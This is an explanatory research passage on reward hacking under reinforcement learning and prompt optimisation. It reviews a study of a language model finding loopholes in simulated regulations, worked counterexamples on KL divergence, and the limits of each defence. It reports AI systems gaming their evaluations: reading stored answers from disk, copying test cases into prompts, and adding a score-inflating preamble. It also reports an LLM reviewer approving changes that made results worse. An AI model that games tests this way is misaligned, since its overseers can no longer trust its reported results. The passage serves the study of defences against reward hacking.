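Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, gave reinforcement learning, best-of-n and two prompt-based methods the same number of rollouts. They built 72 simulated institutions, each with written rules and a score to maximise. A language model simulated the consequences of each plan and scored it. The researchers did not tell the answering model, which had 30 billion parameters, to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule to close it and continued the search.

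In 32 of the simulations, the rules came from real regulations with known loopholes that institutions had since closed, and the researchers removed the corrections. Recall is the share of those corrections whose loophole a method found. Precision is the share of a method's strategies that matched a known loophole. The other 40 simulations had planted loopholes, half of them in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

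| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, realistic planted | Recall, fictional planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 84.3% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

On the historical rules, only reinforcement learning kept both recall and precision high. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weight updates, which let the model keep finding new kinds of loophole after earlier ones had closed. The methods that did not update the weights stayed closer to what the original model would write, or drifted into less feasible plans.

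The results differed for the planted loopholes, where reinforcement learning was roughly level with evolutionary prompting in the realistic settings and well behind best-of-n in the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues think these simulations contain too few loopholes for a longer search to help. A well-known figure from the paper, reinforcement learning's 25-fold lead in score, comes from a single simulation, and Wahi warns against treating it as a general measure.

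Exploitation learned through weight training may also transfer to new tasks. Models trained only on the historical rules found more of the loopholes planted in the simulations than models trained on those simulations. The best version led by more than 15 percentage points, but it was chosen after testing, which exaggerates the difference.

The comparison is less decisive for learned reward models because it measured how well each method finds gaps in written rules, not how well it finds answers that a reward model overrates. It also didn't test a reflective prompt search such as GEPA, which might have found more gaps.

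### Is prompting safer because it moves the model less?

A reward model is usually most reliable on answers like those it learned from. If a prompt changes the answers less than training does, it might leave them where the scores can be trusted. Wahi gives a bound that partly supports this argument. Suppose the reward's error, proxy score minus true quality, always lies within a range of width $M$. Then for any policy $\pi$ and starting policy $\pi_0$,

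$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}.$$

As in the *Align-Pro* proof, the average error can change by at most $M$ times the total variation distance between the old and new answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$.

The bound is useful only when the KL divergence is small. With $M=1$, a divergence of 0.08 lets the gap grow by at most 0.2. At a divergence of 2, the bound is $M$, and the gap could not grow by more than that anyway. By the best-of-n formula, the divergence reaches 2 at about 19 samples, and Gao and colleagues took the divergence to about 10.

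It applies to prompts as well as weights, but only if the developer has limited the KL divergence. Keeping the prompt short does not limit the divergence, and even harmless-looking text can have a large effect, as the trivia about honey and dolphins did on GPT-5 mini's mathematics.

A smaller change to the policy can also do more harm than a larger one. In one of Wahi's examples, a model gives three answers equally often, all of them worthless, and the reward wrongly gives the second a score of 1, so the proxy gap starts at 0.33. A policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time and splits the rest equally has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the original and a gap of 0.15. A policy that raises the second answer to 40% at the expense of the third has a divergence of 0.013 and a gap of 0.40.

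There is some evidence that tight limits on how far a model can move from its starting point favour the crudest exploits. In their 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that trained models' preferences depended more on answer length when the KL budget was smaller. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features. An instruction to write more is also among the easiest for a prompt search to find.

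A second example from Wahi shows that where a reward's errors lie can matter more than how far a method can change the model's behaviour. In this example, a model has five possible answers, and two flawed scorers rate them.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
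| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare answers, d and e, while scorer B overrates the most common one, a. Wahi represents weight training by the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, which can give the answers any probabilities. Limited prompting can only shift probability towards either end of the list, up to a fixed amount. The next table gives the average true quality when each method has optimised as hard as the example allows.

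| Method | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Limited prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under scorer A, limited prompting cannot concentrate the answers on d and e, so most of its improvement is real. Under scorer B, the overrated answer is already common, so a limited shift can make it dominate. The prompt does far more damage under scorer B, even though it moves the answers only about a third as far (a KL divergence of 0.44, compared with 1.22 under scorer A).

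Wahi chose these numbers to make the point, and real prompts do not adjust probabilities by a formula, so the example cannot show how often prompting is safer. It is still a counterexample to the claim that prompting must be safer because it can produce fewer policies or changes the answers less.

### What each defence controls

Developers have several ways to limit exploitation, and each acts on a different part of the process.

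| Defence | What it limits or detects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large changes in the probabilities of answers | Exploits close to the starting model |
| Edit limit | Large changes to the prompt in one round | Short edits with large effects |
| Several judges | Exploits that fool only one judge | Errors that the judges share |
| Held-out evaluation | Gains that disappear on new requests or with a new judge | Errors that the held-out test shares |
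| Reading the prompt | Copied test cases and altered requirements | Effects that the text does not reveal |

A KL penalty is the usual defence in weight training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping early, because true quality depended on the KL divergence the model had reached, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They caution that other settings might give a different result. Liu and colleagues found that a similar restraint made little difference in three of their historical simulations. In those simulations, unrestrained training found 70% of the known loopholes, and the most effective defence, sampling less randomly, reduced this only to 57%. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest setting the KL budget according to the amount of preference data and raising it only slowly as the data grow.

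Edit limits play a similar role for prompts, but they restrict the prompt's text rather than the model's answers. Wahi's production system rejected any revision with more than two edited instructions or one new example. This makes it harder to copy the test set into the prompt in one revision, but a single edit can still replace a long passage, and small edits can add up over many rounds. In PrefPO, an instruction to make minimal changes lowered the hacking rate from 37% to 31%, but it also lowered the pass rate by nearly seven points.

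With any method, a developer can use several judges and either average their scores or prefer answers that all of them rate well over answers that one rates extremely highly. The contract system's preamble would probably have raised its scores less under several judges, since the others might not have weighted the same terms. Adding judges would not help if they all gave long answers higher scores, and repeated optimisation against the same panel can find the weaknesses its members share.

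Held-out evaluation needs both new requests and a different evaluator. New requests show whether a prompt or model has memorised the old ones, but a trick like the preamble will probably work just as well on them if the same judge scores the responses. A different evaluator, ideally a person, can catch the trick.

The held-out set also has to be large enough. On Wahi's largest test, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser used and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 points or more.

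Wahi also recommends including a test case that no system could pass honestly. The idea came from a contract case whose official answer mistakenly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some systems passed it because they had found the stored answers on disk. They scored 100% on the whole test, and 68.1% once they could no longer read the files.

Reviewers can read an optimised prompt and look for exploits, which is the one defence that weight training cannot offer. They can see a copied test case, an instruction to open a file, or a request for exactly 65 sentences where the user wanted at least 50. The contract system's preamble was also visible. If training had taught a model the same habit, a developer could have found it only by noticing it in the answers.

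In Wahi's system, however, an LLM reviewer read every proposed change that passed the automatic checks, and six of the changes it approved made the results worse. One lowered the pass rate on a test from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught all six only by rerunning the tests. In one run with full records, testing used about 45 million tokens, while writing and reviewing the changes used about 15,000. Longer prompts are also harder to check by reading, and TextGrad's prompts ended up nearly fifteen times as long as the originals.
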